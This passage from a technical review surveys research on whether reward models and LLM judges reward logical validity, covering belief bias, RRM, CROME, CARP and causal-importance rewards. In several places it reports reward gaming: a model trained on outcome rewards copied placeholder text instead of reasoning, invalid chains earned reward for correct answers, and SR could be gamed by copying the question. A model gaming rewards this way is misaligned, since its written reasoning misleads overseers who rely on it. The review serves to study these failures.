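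The two directions were similar. Their cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones, was between about 0.5 and 0.64 in the two main models. For control directions from two other yes-or-no tasks, cosine similarity with the validity direction was between −0.17 and 0.13.

While the model was doing one task, the team then added or subtracted the other task's direction in the activations, whichever would push against the model's original answer. In some of the later layers, the plausibility direction reversed most judgements of validity, and the validity direction reversed most judgements of plausibility. This is causal evidence that the two directions overlap. However, these layers are close to the output, so part of what the directions share may be a general tendency to answer "yes" or "no". The controls make this less likely, but they don't rule it out because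 "harmless" is not an affirmative answer in the way that "true" and "valid" are.

Separating validity from plausibility reduced the bias considerably. Bertolazzi and colleagues subtracted the average activation in the plausibility task from the average in the validity task, multiplied the difference by 1.5 and added the result to the model's activations at one layer. For Qwen2.5-32B, the content effect fell from 0.348 to 0.072, and accuracy rose slightly, from 81.6 to 82.2 per cent. The model made nearly as many errors as before, but they depended much less on plausibility. For Qwen3-14B, the content effect fell from 0.213 to 0.043. Its reported accuracy rose from 86.5 to 96.7 per cent, but the paper gives the same figure for this model when it reasons step by step, so 96.7 may be a copying error.

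Reasoning step by step before answering also reduced the content effect, to 0.096 for Qwen2.5-32B and below 0.02 for Qwen3-14B. The similarity between the two directions did not change significantly, so the overlap can't fully explain the bias. Other models benefit less. *Abstract Activation Spaces for Content-Invariant Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that written reasoning often justifies the plausible answer. In one example, a model called an invalid syllogism valid, apparently because birds are obviously not cows.

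Bertolazzi and colleagues suspect that the training data cause the overlap. Valid arguments in ordinary text usually have true premises, so a model rarely sees a valid argument for a false conclusion. They did not test this explanation, but it would apply equally to reward models trained on ordinary solutions.

### Reward models trained on deduction

Thatikonda, Buntine and Shareghi trained outcome reward models for deductive logic in *Logical Reasoning with Outcome Reward Models for Test-Time Scaling* (EMNLP 2025). Each problem gives premises and asks whether a statement is true, false or uncertain. The problems came from three collections: FOLIO, with about 1,000 training problems written by people, and ProverQA and JustLogic, with about 5,000 each.

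GPT-4o wrote eight or ten reasoning chains for each problem, and the team labelled each chain by its final answer. For each collection, the team trained a separate version of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to predict these labels.

They also collected what they call echoes by telling GPT-4o that a wrong answer was correct, for example that the answer was "true" when it was "false". The model often argued for the wrong answer. GPT-4o then judged whether the reasoning followed from the input, and they kept only the wrong chains that it approved. This increased the number of incorrect chains for FOLIO from 2,626 to 11,722. Their counts imply that GPT-4o approved about 69 per cent of the wrong echoes for FOLIO and 55 per cent for ProverQA. GPT-4o therefore often failed to recognise its own bad arguments, even when asked explicitly about logic.

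One of their examples is close to a test of belief bias. The premises state that William Dickinson sat in the House of Commons and supported the Portland Whigs, and that supporters of the Portland Whigs did not get a seat in Parliament. It follows that he did not get a seat. When told that the answer was "uncertain", GPT-4o used its knowledge that the House of Commons is part of Parliament to argue that the premises conflict, and then approved this reasoning. Training on such chains as negative examples might teach a reward model to keep to the stated premises.

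Thatikonda and colleagues used the reward models for best-of-N selection with four language models and compared the results with a majority vote:

- On ProverQA and JustLogic, the reward models consistently beat the vote, and echoes brought a further gain on ProverQA.
- On FOLIO, the model trained without echoes beat the vote only up to 16 samples, while the one trained with echoes stayed ahead at every sample size.
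- Training on 40 ordinary chains per FOLIO problem instead of 10 did not match the gain from echoes, so the benefit did not come just from having more data.

On JustLogic, the reward model nearly always picked a right answer if any sample contained one. This is little evidence that the model checks inferences, since it could be solving the problems itself and comparing answers. The labels are also less informative about reasoning than in mathematics, because a random guess among three possible answers is right a third of the time. Thatikonda and colleagues acknowledge that they did not verify the reasoning and that their method risks reinforcing flawed arguments. They also did not report results separately for believable and unbelievable conclusions.

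Chi and Wang (2026), in *Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models*, use labels that track validity much more closely. They start from a correct chain in symbolic logic, insert an error at one step and recompute the later steps so that the rest stays coherent. They verify that the altered step can't be derived from the lines before it, then translate the correct and altered chains into ordinary language. Process reward models trained on these pairs were better at choosing among eight answers to logic problems. Chi and Wang describe the transfer to mathematics as preliminary.

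### Judges and plausible explanations

Researchers have tested language models prompted to act as judges more directly than they have tested trained reward models. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) lists "fallacy oversight" as a bias, meaning that a judge may ignore a logical error and look only at whether the result is right. Its example is "3.8 has fewer digits, so 3.8 > 3.11", which has the same fault as the rose argument. The conclusion is true, but the reason given does not support it.

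Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, measured how explanations affect 14 judges that can process images. Each judge saw an image, a question and a proposed answer, and decided whether the answer was correct. The team kept the answer the same and changed only the explanation. The table gives average rejection rates in per cent:

| Explanation | Wrong answers rejected | Correct answers rejected |
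|---|---|---|
| None | 42.4 | 23.3 |
| Plain justification | 29.7 | 12.6 |
| Reasoning chain | 28.6 | 11.7 |
| Deliberately persuasive argument | 29.9 | 12.6 |

The judges became more willing to accept any answer, but on average no better or worse at telling correct answers from wrong ones. Overall accuracy fell by less than 2 points, because accepting more correct answers nearly made up for accepting more wrong ones. Dube, Rotello and Heit argued in 2010 that belief bias in people is also a shift in willingness to accept conclusions.

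The content of the explanation mattered. Generic text with no specific support made judges slightly more likely to reject an answer, and an explanation written for a different question made them much more likely to reject it. Persuasive explanations misled judges even on a set of easy questions, lowering their rejection of wrong answers from 84 to 77 per cent, although the judges answered 93 per cent of these questions correctly themselves. Two of the 14 judges, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna, rejected more wrong answers when they saw explanations.

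Such a shift, like the free constant in the preference loss, matters mainly when a judge has to accept or reject a single answer. These judges were checking answers against images, so the experiment shows that plausible text can influence a verdict, but it doesn't show that the judges mistake invalid inferences for valid ones.

### What this implies for reward models

No known experiment has tested trained reward models on both valid arguments with unbelievable conclusions and invalid arguments with believable ones. The results for language models are relevant because most reward models are built on language models. For instance, Thatikonda and colleagues' reward models belong to the Qwen2.5 family, in which Bertolazzi and colleagues found content effects. If validity and plausibility overlap in a reward model's internal state, its score may mix them too. Most reward models also score arguments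 without writing out any reasoning, the condition in which language models showed the most bias.

Further training could change this. Chan, Zhao and Gaizauskas (2025) make a similar point in *Position* about base models, which are trained only to continue text. They gave 13 base models prompts such as "If Ann had lunch, then Sam made dinner. Sam made dinner. Therefore," and most tended to continue with "Ann had lunch", which does not follow. They argue that this is not evidence of a reasoning bias, because the models were not trained to give correct answers, and that such findings may not hold after training to follow instructions.

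The same caution applies to reward models, because their training changes the objective again. Training on Chi and Wang's pairs might weaken the influence of plausibility, while training on preferences from hurried annotators might strengthen it. The near-perfect results of the strongest language models don't show that reward models built on them would be unbiased, because a model that can judge validity when asked may not do so when it is trained to predict final answers.

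Researchers could test this directly by giving a reward model all four kinds of syllogism, with a prompt asking whether the conclusion follows if the premises are true, and comparing the average scores. Suppose they were 0.9 for valid and believable, 0.5 for valid and unbelievable, 0.7 for invalid and believable, and 0.2 for invalid and unbelievable. Validity would raise the score by 0.25 on average and believability by 0.45. The model would distinguish valid from invalid arguments to some extent, but it would still score the rose argument higher than the whale argument.

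## Training preference reward models on counterfactual examples

Preference reward models can learn to reward length, tone or formatting instead of validity, because these features often predict which response is labeled as better. Several teams have tried to prevent this by training on counterfactual examples, in which these features don't predict the label. This has worked well for relevance and style. Whether it works for validity depends on how the two responses in each pair differ, and the published methods mostly vary something other than validity.

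### Why length predicts preference

In *RRM*, Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2024) used a public collection of about 700,000 preference pairs. The chosen response was the longer one in about 60 per cent of them, so a model that always picked the longer response would do better than guessing.

Training does not necessarily correct this. Suppose S is how much better one response is than the other, and A is how much longer it is. A model might predict the preference as

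P(first response preferred) = σ( b_S · S + b_A · A )

If A equals S in every training pair, a model with b_S = 1 and b_A = 0 makes the same predictions as a model with b_S = 0 and b_A = 1, and therefore has the same loss. Their predictions differ only on pairs in which the better response is not the longer one. Real data contain such pairs, but a model can reduce its loss considerably before it has to learn from them. Liu and colleagues make the same argument for any feature that correlates closely enough with quality, including bold type and stock opening phrases.

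### Scores on mathematical comparisons

In 2024, one open preference model scored 94.7 per cent in the Reasoning category of *RewardBench* (2024), where mathematics and code count equally. Guessing gives 50 per cent. Scores on other tests were lower. On *RM-Bench* (2024), where guessing also gives 50 per cent, the preference reward model Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B scored 60.6 per cent in mathematics.

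*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) made the task harder by giving the reward model one correct response and three incorrect ones, which lowers the accuracy of random guessing to 25 per cent. For its Focus category, a language model slightly rewrote each prompt, and the answers to the rewritten prompts served as the off-topic alternatives.

| Model | Type | Mathematics | Focus |
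|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | preference reward model | 77.6 | 98.4 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | preference reward model | 77.0 | 96.4 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | preference reward model | 62.8 | 96.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | language model as judge | 89.8 | 80.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | language model as judge | 85.2 | 84.1 |

The best preference reward model almost never chose an off-topic answer, but it chose the correct mathematical answer only 77.6 per cent of the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro did better on mathematics but chose off-topic answers more often. If scores are normally distributed, 77.6 per cent corresponds to ranking roughly 90 per cent of pairs correctly, so the result is better than it looks beside the older benchmarks. Its standard error is about 3 points, based on 183 mathematics prompts.

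These figures date from 2025. *RM-OPD* (Su, Pan and colleagues, 2026) reports more recent ones for a 7-billion-parameter reward model that writes a critique before choosing. Training it on mathematical comparisons raised its score on RewardBench's mathematics problems from 86.6 to 96.4 per cent. But training it only on safety comparisons raised the same score to 92.6 per cent, so more than half of the improvement did not require mathematical training pairs.

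"Correct" again mainly describes the answer. Malik and colleagues used majority voting to find candidate sets with one right answer and three wrong ones, then checked every set by hand.

### A causal graph of preference

A causal graph shows variables as points and direct influences as arrows. In Liu and colleagues' graph, the prompt and the two responses determine a contextual signal, which is how much better one response serves the prompt than the other. The contextual signal influences the preference label. The two responses also determine an artefact, which does not depend on the prompt:

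- prompt, responses → contextual signal → label
- responses → artefact → label (the arrow into the label is the one to remove)

This definition of an artefact is a problem for reasoning. The line "4 × 6 = 26" is wrong whatever the prompt asks, and whether one line follows from another usually depends only on the text of the response. Validity is therefore an artefact in the graph, as length is.

*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, which introduced the method CROME, instead divides features into causal and spurious attributes. Causal attributes, such as factuality and relevance, determine the quality of an answer, while spurious attributes, such as length and formatting, only correlate with it. In the paper's causal graph, the true reward depends only on the question and the causal attributes. Validity can be a causal attribute if someone specifies it as one.

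### RRM: adding responses to other prompts

RRM creates extra training pairs by moving responses between prompts. For each prompt, Liu and colleagues combine its two responses with the two responses to each of two other randomly chosen prompts, which gives six responses and 15 possible pairs. One is the original pair, eight contain one on-topic response, and six contain none. They label the on-topic response as the winner in each of the eight mixed pairs and label the six off-topic pairs as ties.

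In the earlier pen problem, Maya buys 4 packs of 6 pens and gives 9 away. Suppose the other prompts are a problem about a train and a request for a poem.

| Pair | Response A | Response B | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4 × 6 = 24. 24 − 9 = 15 | 4 × 6 = 26. 26 − 9 = 17 | A |
| One off-topic response | 4 × 6 = 26. 26 − 9 = 17 | a long, correct solution to the train problem | A |
| Two off-topic responses | a long, correct solution to the train problem | a short poem | tie |

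The long solution loses to one short solution and ties with another, so its length no longer predicts a win. These pairs also train the model to be sensitive to the question. Xu and colleagues later tested this sensitivity by shuffling questions, and then called for causality-aware reward models.

In the second row, however, an invalid solution beats a valid one. Liu and colleagues justify this rule by assuming that the rejected response is still acceptable, since a language model usually wrote it for that prompt. A wrong solution to a mathematical problem fits that assumption poorly. The label is still defensible because a solution about trains is no use to someone asking about pens, but the reward model learns only about relevance from this pair.

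Most of the new pairs would be too easy to be useful. Liu and colleagues ran an ordinary reward model on half of them and kept those where its prediction was off by at least 0.2. For a tie, the model had to give one off-topic response at least a 70 per cent probability of being better. Their totals imply that about a third of the examined pairs qualified, so the ordinary model often did not clearly favour the relevant answer, or strongly favoured one of two irrelevant answers.

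The new data reduced the influence of length. When selecting the best of 64 responses, the ordinary model picked responses averaging 2,992 characters, while RRM's picks averaged 1,770. RRM also did better on a measure of quality that adjusts for length. In another test, the team added "Sure, here is the response:" to a tenth of the preferred responses in the training data. RRM was less likely than the ordinary model to select responses with this opening. Overall accuracy on RewardBench rose from 80.61 to 84.15 per cent, but accuracy in the Reasoning category fell from 94.58 to 90.62. Liu and colleagues suggest that artefacts matter less in mathematics and code.

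They also claim to prove that training on these pairs removes the arrow from artefact to label, but the added pairs do not strictly guarantee this. A flexible model could learn to prefer the on-topic response when there is only one, predict a tie when there is none, and prefer the longer response when both are on topic. These rules fit all the added pairs but leave the length bias intact in comparisons between on-topic responses, which are the ones that matter. By the same reasoning, the ties need not destroy a model's sensitivity to validity, because the model can learn to apply it only to on-topic responses.

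### CROME: altering one attribute

CROME changes the responses themselves. Its procedure has four steps:

1. A language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash in the main experiments, lists the causal attributes relevant to the task.
2. The same model rewrites a response to make it better or worse on one attribute, with as little other change as possible. The better version gets the "chosen" label.
3. Some pairs, both original and rewritten, appear again under an unrelated question, with a tie as the label.
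4. A filter keeps the new pairs that an ordinary reward model gets wrong or is unsure about.

For the pen problem, the attribute could be accuracy. The original response is "Four packs of 6 make 24 pens. After giving 9 away, Maya has 15 left." The degraded version is "Four packs of 6 make 26 pens. After giving 9 away, Maya has 17 left." The original is preferred for the pen problem, but the two responses tie when the question is "Why do leaves change colour in autumn?"

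The tie is more useful when the rewrite changes something besides the quality it targets. Suppose the original response is "15 pens" and the language model makes it more complete by adding the working. The new version is better but also longer. When both versions are paired with the question about leaves, the working adds nothing but length, so the tie trains the reward model not to reward length for its own sake.

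For tied pairs, the loss is

−½ [ log σ(d) + log σ(−d) ]

where d is the difference between the two scores. It is lowest, at 0.69, when the scores are equal, and rises to 1.13 when they differ by 2 points. CROME adds this to the usual Bradley–Terry loss for the other pairs. (The published formula subtracts it, which would push tied scores apart, but the accompanying text describes the opposite effect.)

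*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* reports large gains from CROME for reward models built on Gemma 2 9B. In the version that reads both responses together, RewardBench accuracy was 81.22 per cent with ordinary training, 82.54 with RRM and 87.84 with CROME. In the Reasoning category, the figures were 85.88, 87.27 and 94.39. Accuracy rose from 59.97 to 72.71 per cent on reWordBench, which rewords or reformats the inputs without changing their meaning, although CROME's training did not include those particular changes. CROME also selected better solutions to GSM8K problems than ordinary training or RRM.

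The tied pairs contributed to these results, because every version of CROME trained with some kind of tied pair did better than one trained on the attribute changes alone.

The paper also offers a theorem that training on perfect single-attribute changes recovers the true causes of the reward, with an error that grows only slowly with the number of spurious attributes. The theorem assumes that changing a causal attribute never changes a spurious one. This conflicts with the paper's reason for using unrelated questions, which is that changing clarity may also change length. The paper acknowledges that the theory is idealised and that language models cannot isolate an attribute perfectly.

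CROME's degraded solution to the pen problem comes close to teaching validity, because its step 4 × 6 = 26 does not follow. But the reward model can also reject the solution for containing a false statement or a wrong final answer. A general instruction to reduce accuracy may also produce false facts much more often than faulty inferences.

### CARP: predicting the prompt from the response

In *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026) leave the training pairs unchanged and add a measure of relevance to the loss. Their method, CARP, tries to reconstruct the prompt from the response. They reason that a response that addresses the prompt should contain enough information to recover what the prompt was about.

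The team converted each prompt into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents it inside the language model Llama 3. They converted each response into a list of features, of which only 192 were active. They then trained a linear decoder on 20,000 prompts, with four responses each, to predict the prompt's embedding from a response's features. Responses to the same prompt share its subject but differ in length and tone, so the decoder does best by relying on the features they share.

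The reconstruction error s is the squared distance between the predicted embedding and the real one. A low error means that the response matches the prompt well. The loss for the reward model becomes

−log σ( r(x, y_chosen) − r(x, y_rejected) + k · (s_chosen − s_rejected) )

where k sets the strength of the new term. Suppose the chosen response leads by 2 points. Without the new term, the loss is 0.13. If the chosen response also matches the prompt better and the term equals −1, the loss rises to 0.31, and training pushes the scores further apart. If the chosen response matches the prompt less well and the term equals 1, the loss falls to 0.05 and there is less pressure to widen the lead. Lu and colleagues show that the ideal reward under this loss is the ordinary reward minus k · s.

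For the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2, accuracy over all RewardBench pairs rose from 83.22 to 86.83 per cent. The unweighted average of the four categories rose less, from 83.09 to 85.42, because the Chat and Safety scores fell. Lu and colleagues had expected a problem with safety, since a proper refusal of a harmful request can look off-topic, and they switched off the new term in the most extreme cases.

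The tests of the decoder itself reveal what kind of signal it supplies. Lu and colleagues took 300 preference pairs, a third of them mathematical, and had GPT-4o-mini rewrite each chosen response to be longer or more flattering without changing its factual content. The table shows how often the decoder had a lower error for the chosen response than for the alternative:

| Alternative to the chosen response | Helpfulness | Mathematics | Safety | All |
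|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stylistic rewrite | 86 | 93 | 84 | 87.7 |
| Rejected response | 53 | 47 | 46 | 48.7 |

The mathematical pairs came from RewardBench 2, so each had a correct chosen solution and an incorrect rejected one. The decoder did no better than guessing on them, as one would expect from a measure of relevance. "4 × 6 = 24, so 15 are left" and "4 × 6 = 26, so 17 are left" are both recognisably about Maya's pens, and either is enough to reconstruct the problem's subject. A padded rewrite has a higher error because it contains more material unrelated to the problem.

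Lu and colleagues find the result near 50 per cent reassuring because it means the decoder adds something the human labels do not contain. They also acknowledge that the decoder may reward responses that are on topic but factually wrong.

The 87.7 per cent is less clearly a success than they suggest. In their theory, the decoder's output barely depends on artefacts. If so, an original and a rewrite with the same content would have nearly the same error, and the decoder would favour each about half the time. A strong preference for the original helps to counter length bias, but it means style affects the measure. The result is also slightly optimistic, because the team used accuracy on this same test to decide when to stop training the decoder.

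Two solutions that differ in one inference have almost the same subject matter, and therefore almost the same s. The new term in the ideal reward formula nearly cancels when the two are compared, so CARP ranks them as the ordinary reward model would.

### Higher Reasoning scores without better checking

Even so, CARP raised accuracy in RewardBench's Reasoning category by 7 points. This gain is easier to interpret alongside the results for RRM and CROME. All the reward models in the table started from the same 9-billion-parameter Gemma model. Some took both responses as input together, while the others were trained with the Bradley–Terry loss and scored each response separately.

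| Training data | Form | Ordinary | RRM | CROME | CARP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 700,000 mixed pairs | together | 94.58 | 90.62 | – | – |
| UltraFeedback | together | 85.88 | 87.27 | 94.39 | – |
| UltraFeedback | separately | 91.17 | 94.35 | 95.70 | – |
| 70,000 of the mixed pairs | separately | 82.88 | 91.40 | – | 89.87 |

The rows come from three different papers, so small differences between them mean little. But RRM lowered the score by 4 points in one experiment and raised it by 8.5 in another. The ordinary model trained on 700,000 pairs also did about as well as CROME in the same form. The choice of training data therefore seems to matter at least as much as the counterfactual examples.

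A higher Reasoning score is weak evidence that a reward model has learned to check inferences. CARP's gain shows this most clearly. Its decoder could not distinguish correct solutions from incorrect ones, at least on the RewardBench 2 pairs, yet adding its signal improved the Reasoning score. The likely explanation is that length or tone had been lowering the ordinary model's score, and reducing their influence let the model use what it had already learned. RRM, which also has no signal of correctness beyond the original labels, did even better on the same data.

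None of the three methods removes the free constant in the preference loss either, because they all still compare responses to the same prompt.

### A pair that differs only in validity

To teach validity, a training pair would need two solutions to the same problem that are alike in length, tone and wording but differ in whether one inference follows. It is difficult to make such pairs by editing an ordinary step. If someone changes "24 pens" to "26 pens" and leaves the next line as "24 − 9 = 15", a reward model can detect that the two lines conflict. If they also change the next line to match, the solution ends in 17, and the model can detect the wrong answer. Either way, it can rank the better solution higher without checking whether any inference follows.

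One way out is to change the reason for a true statement and leave the statement alone:

- **Chosen:** 24 is even and 9 is odd, so an odd number of pens is left. 24 − 9 = 15. Answer: 15
- **Rejected:** 24 is above 9 and 9 is odd, so an odd number of pens is left. 24 − 9 = 15. Answer: 15

Every statement in both solutions is true, and both reach the right answer. But the reason given in the rejected solution does not support its conclusion, because that reason would still be true if Maya had started with 25 pens.

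Training on a single pair like this could simply teach a model to reward the word "even". The training set would also need pairs in which the same words have the opposite effect. For example, "24 is above 9, so Maya has some pens left" is valid, while "24 is even, so Maya has some pens left" is not. Across both pairs, neither phrase alone predicts the label, so the model has to use the phrase together with the conclusion. Pairs of equally valid solutions in different styles, labelled as ties, would discourage it from relying on style.

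The labels could not come from final answers, because these are the same in each pair. Hurried annotators might not notice the difference in reasoning. An expert or an automatic prover would have to decide which inferences are valid.

### Models trained on single faulty steps

Chi and Wang have come closest to training preference reward models on counterfactual examples, although they trained process reward models. They paired each correct reasoning chain with a copy that has one broken step. Both versions use the same names, background and vocabulary, which removes most differences in style.

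The trained reward models chose among eight candidate answers on seven tests of logical reasoning. With Llama 3.1, average accuracy rose from 52.8 per cent for the untrained selector to 59.1 per cent. One of the largest gains was 10 points on HANS, a test designed to expose models that rely on superficial patterns to judge whether one sentence implies another. With Qwen2.5, the average rose from 56.7 to 61.5 per cent, but a version adapted to mathematics reached 61.0 per cent without training on any of the new pairs.

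The transfer to mathematics was weak. On ProcessBench, where the model has to find the first wrong step, the average F1 rose from 4.1 to 10.0 with 5,000 training examples and to 19.2 with 20,000. Even the model that Zhang and colleagues trained on the Math-Shepherd labels scored higher, at 28.9.

Most of the pairs also allow a shortcut. For ordinary errors, Chi and Wang discard an example if the altered conclusion still follows from the earlier steps. This guarantees that the step is wrong, but it also excludes bad reasons for conclusions that the earlier steps do support, like the one about an odd number of pens. Some of their "structural" errors, such as applying a rule in the wrong direction, may include bad reasons of this kind, because the prover checks the form of those steps instead of whether the conclusion can be derived. Chi and Wang do not report separate results for structural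 errors in their main experiments. They also tested whether five general language models could find the altered steps, but their results table does not include their own reward models.

*VersaPRM* (2025) describes another attempt to create faulty steps by having a language model edit correct ones. One of its five error types is "non-sequitur", which the paper defines as introducing information irrelevant to the question. Even this category therefore concerns relevance, rather than whether a conclusion follows, as the term usually implies.

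No known preference reward model has been trained on pairs that differ only in the validity of one inference. Chi and Wang's data would be a reasonable start, since each correct chain already has a faulty counterpart that could serve as the rejected response. A fair test would then use new pairs in which both solutions reach the same true conclusion but only one gives a reason that supports it.

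## Rewarding reasoning that the answer depends on

Developers can also test whether a language model's answer depends on the reasoning chain it wrote, and reward the model if it does. This approach needs no labels for validity. It can make a model rely more on its written steps, but the steps don't have to be valid to earn the reward.

An outcome reward gives a correct answer the same score whether the model's chain solved the problem, contained an error or had no effect on the answer. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) give an extreme example in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*. They trained a small Llama model on Futoshiki, a number puzzle similar to sudoku. Their prompt marked the place for the chain with the words "reasoning process here". By the end of training, the model just copied those words and gave an answer.

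In *FaithCoT-Bench* (2025), 185 of 790 correct answers (23 per cent) have chains that do not reflect how the model reached the answer. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) measured validity itself on synthetic grade-school problems. The share of correct answers with an invalid chain rose from 0.5 per cent on problems that needed 15 operations to 31.6 per cent on those that needed 23. An outcome reward would reinforce all of these chains because their answers are correct.

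Chang and Geng (2026) call this "Reward Entrenchment" in *Epistemic Regret Minimization*. Each reward strengthens the flawed reasoning, and the flaw may not show until the model meets problems where its shortcut fails.

### Importance and sufficiency

Yu and colleagues introduced two measures of a reasoning chain. **Causal Importance of Reasoning** (CIR) is a measure of how much the model's answer depends on the chain. They cut the chain off after each token, make the model answer immediately, and record the probability p_k of the answer it originally gave. With T tokens in the full chain,

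CIR = (1/T) × Σ JS(p_k, p_T), summed from k = 1 to T

where JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of how different two probability distributions are. Here, each distribution has only two outcomes, the original answer and anything else, so

JS(p, q) = H((p + q)/2) − ½ [ H(p) + H(q) ]

with H(p) = −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p). The divergence is 0 if the two probabilities are equal and at most 0.69.

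The table compares two invented four-step chains. To keep the example short, it cuts them after each step instead of each token.

| Steps kept | Chain A: probability | Chain A: divergence | Chain B: probability | Chain B: divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.430 | 0.90 | 0.005 |
| 2 | 0.10 | 0.430 | 0.93 | 0.001 |
| 3 | 0.20 | 0.332 | 0.95 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.95 | 0 | 0.95 | 0 |
| **Average (CIR)** | | **0.298** | | **0.001** |

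Chain A has a high CIR because the model needed all four steps to reach its answer. Chain B has a CIR near zero because the answer was almost settled after one step. Yu and colleagues do not state the base of their logarithm, but with base 2, the CIR would be 0.43 for chain A and 0.002 for chain B.

Good reasoning can have a low CIR. If a model finds the answer in the second step and checks it in the next two, the probabilities might be 0.10, 0.95, 0.95 and 0.95. The CIR would be 0.11, about a third of chain A's, because checking doesn't change the answer. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) raises a similar objection to tests that remove single steps. If a model reaches the answer by several routes, removing one has no effect, so genuine reasoning can look decorative.

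CIR also depends on how hard the problem is for the model. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) reports an experiment in which a Gemma model continued a chain of reasoning after one step had been altered. Changes in wording affected the answer in 6.5 per cent of cases on GSM8K, while changes in numbers affected it in 64.5 per cent on a harder arithmetic task. A statistical analysis attributed nearly all of the explained variation to difficulty rather than to the kind of change.

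The other measure, **Sufficiency of Reasoning** (SR), tests whether a second model can follow the chain without the question. Yu and colleagues delete the answer from the chain and ask GPT-4o-mini to infer it, once with the question and once without. SR is 1 if the two replies agree and 0 if they don't.

In the pen problem, the chain "4 packs of 6 make 24 pens, and 24 − 9 = 15" still leads to 15 after the deletion, with or without the question, so its SR is 1. The plan "Multiply the packs by the pack size and subtract the pens given away" is correct, but its SR is 0 because GPT-4o-mini can't carry it out without the numbers in the question.

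Yu and colleagues call the measure permissive because a chain can leave out steps and still score 1. Taken literally, the formula would also give an empty chain a score of 1 if GPT-4o-mini replied "no answer found" both times. They presumably do not count two such replies as agreement, since they interpret an SR near zero as a sign that chains are too vague to follow.

### Effects of training on the final answer

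The main experiment trained Qwen2.5-3B separately on each of 40 tasks from Reasoning Gym, a collection of automatically generated puzzles and exercises. Each task had 20,000 training problems.

CIR fell in 19 of the 40 tasks and SR in 17, so outcome rewards don't reliably improve either measure, though they didn't lower it in most tasks. But 18 tasks ended with a CIR below 0.1, which means that the chain had little effect on the answer.

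To find out whether the model needed its chains, Yu and colleagues trained it again to answer directly. On tasks where CIR and SR had both ended below 0.15, the model trained to reason did about 5 percentage points worse than the one trained to answer directly, but on the other tasks it did about 18 points better. This supports their explanation that the model learned some tasks without using its chains.

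CIR and SR both rose reliably on tasks where accuracy improved by more than 50 points. They also rose on the hardest MATH problems, CIR from 0.23 to 0.51 and SR from 0.23 to 0.42, as accuracy went from 11 to 56 per cent. The problem may therefore be less serious for difficult mathematics than for the Reasoning Gym puzzles.

### Adding the measures to the reward

Yu and colleagues then added either measure to the outcome reward:

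reward = outcome reward + SR
reward = outcome reward + CIR

Of the several weights tested, 1 worked best for both measures. Adding either measure to the reward raised that measure and usually the other too. Accuracy stayed about the same as with the outcome reward alone.

A model could increase its SR just by copying the question into its chain. A stricter version of SR controls for this by first deleting any paraphrase of the question from the chain. It rose too, so copying can't explain the whole improvement.

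Fine-tuning the model on worked solutions before reinforcement learning was also effective. On eight tasks where both measures had been close to zero, fine-tuning on 64 solutions from OpenAI's o3-mini raised CIR to about 0.4 and SR to about 0.65 by the end of training.

Under the sufficiency reward, a wrong answer with a self-contained chain earns as much (0 + 1) as a correct answer with a vague chain (1 + 0). Neither formula requires any step to be valid.

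Yu and colleagues print an example of this result from a model trained with the sufficiency reward. The task is to find the smallest number of swaps that makes a string of 1s and 0s alternate. The model counts 10 swaps for each of the two possible patterns and concludes that the minimum is −1, "because both scenarios require the same number of swaps". This does not follow, and the string needs only three swaps.

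After training with the importance reward, the model writes two lists of unexplained numbers and then answers 557, which is in neither list. Such a chain could easily have a high CIR, because nothing before the last line makes 557 more likely. These are single examples, but Yu and colleagues report that models trained with either reward generally wrote chains with more concrete steps and calculations.

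### Changing the order of the steps

*CRoS* (October 2026) argues that cutting off a chain confuses reliance on reasoning with loss of information. If a model writes little useful reasoning and then guesses, its answer will change wherever the chain is cut, so it gets a high CIR.

In its experiments, the 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model wrote reasoning chains averaging 316 tokens after training with CIR, compared with 1,890 after training with the outcome reward alone. After CIR training, 31 per cent of the steps were informative, compared with 52 per cent after training with the outcome reward alone.

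CRoS keeps all the steps but scrambles their order. It treats each line as a step and uses a frozen copy of the model, saved before training, to measure how much the scrambling lowers the probability of the original answer:

F = ℓ(original chain) − average of ℓ(scrambled chains)

Here, ℓ is the average log-probability of the answer's tokens, given the question and the chain. The method uses two scrambled versions of each chain, both ordered quite differently from the original, and excludes chains with fewer than four steps.

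Suppose the answer is a single token with a probability of 0.95 after the original chain, and 0.60 and 0.40 after the two scrambled ones. Then

F = ln 0.95 − ½ (ln 0.60 + ln 0.40) = −0.05 + 0.71 = 0.66

Only correct answers receive the extra reward. The method ranks a problem's correct responses by F and spaces their extra rewards evenly from −0.3 to 0.3. With five correct responses, the extra rewards are −0.3, −0.15, 0, 0.15 and 0.3. Since a correct answer is worth 1 and the reward for proper formatting is at most 0.2, a wrong answer can't earn more than a correctly formatted right one.

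To show that F depends less on content, *CRoS* describes a test that inserted a sentence revealing the answer at different points in a chain. Ideally, the sentence's position would not affect a measure's value. F varied from 0.07 to 0.12, a measure based on truncation from 0.25 to 0.68, and one based on inserted errors from 0.36 to 0.54. These ranges are not comparable, because F is a difference in log-probabilities and the other two are shares of answers that change. F's highest value was about 70 per cent above its lowest, compared with 50 per cent for the measure based on inserted errors.

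A reward based on scrambling also favours reasoning with a strict sequence, even when a valid argument doesn't need one. If a solution adds up three separate cases, for example, their order doesn't matter, so a model could rely on all three and still give nearly the same answer after some reorderings.

### Results on unseen puzzles

Gemma 3 trained on two kinds of puzzle, one about relationships between people and one about filling in a number grid. The test used five other datasets of logic problems and games, chosen because reasoning improved accuracy on them. The main result comes from 100 problems per dataset, and an appendix repeats the test with 500.

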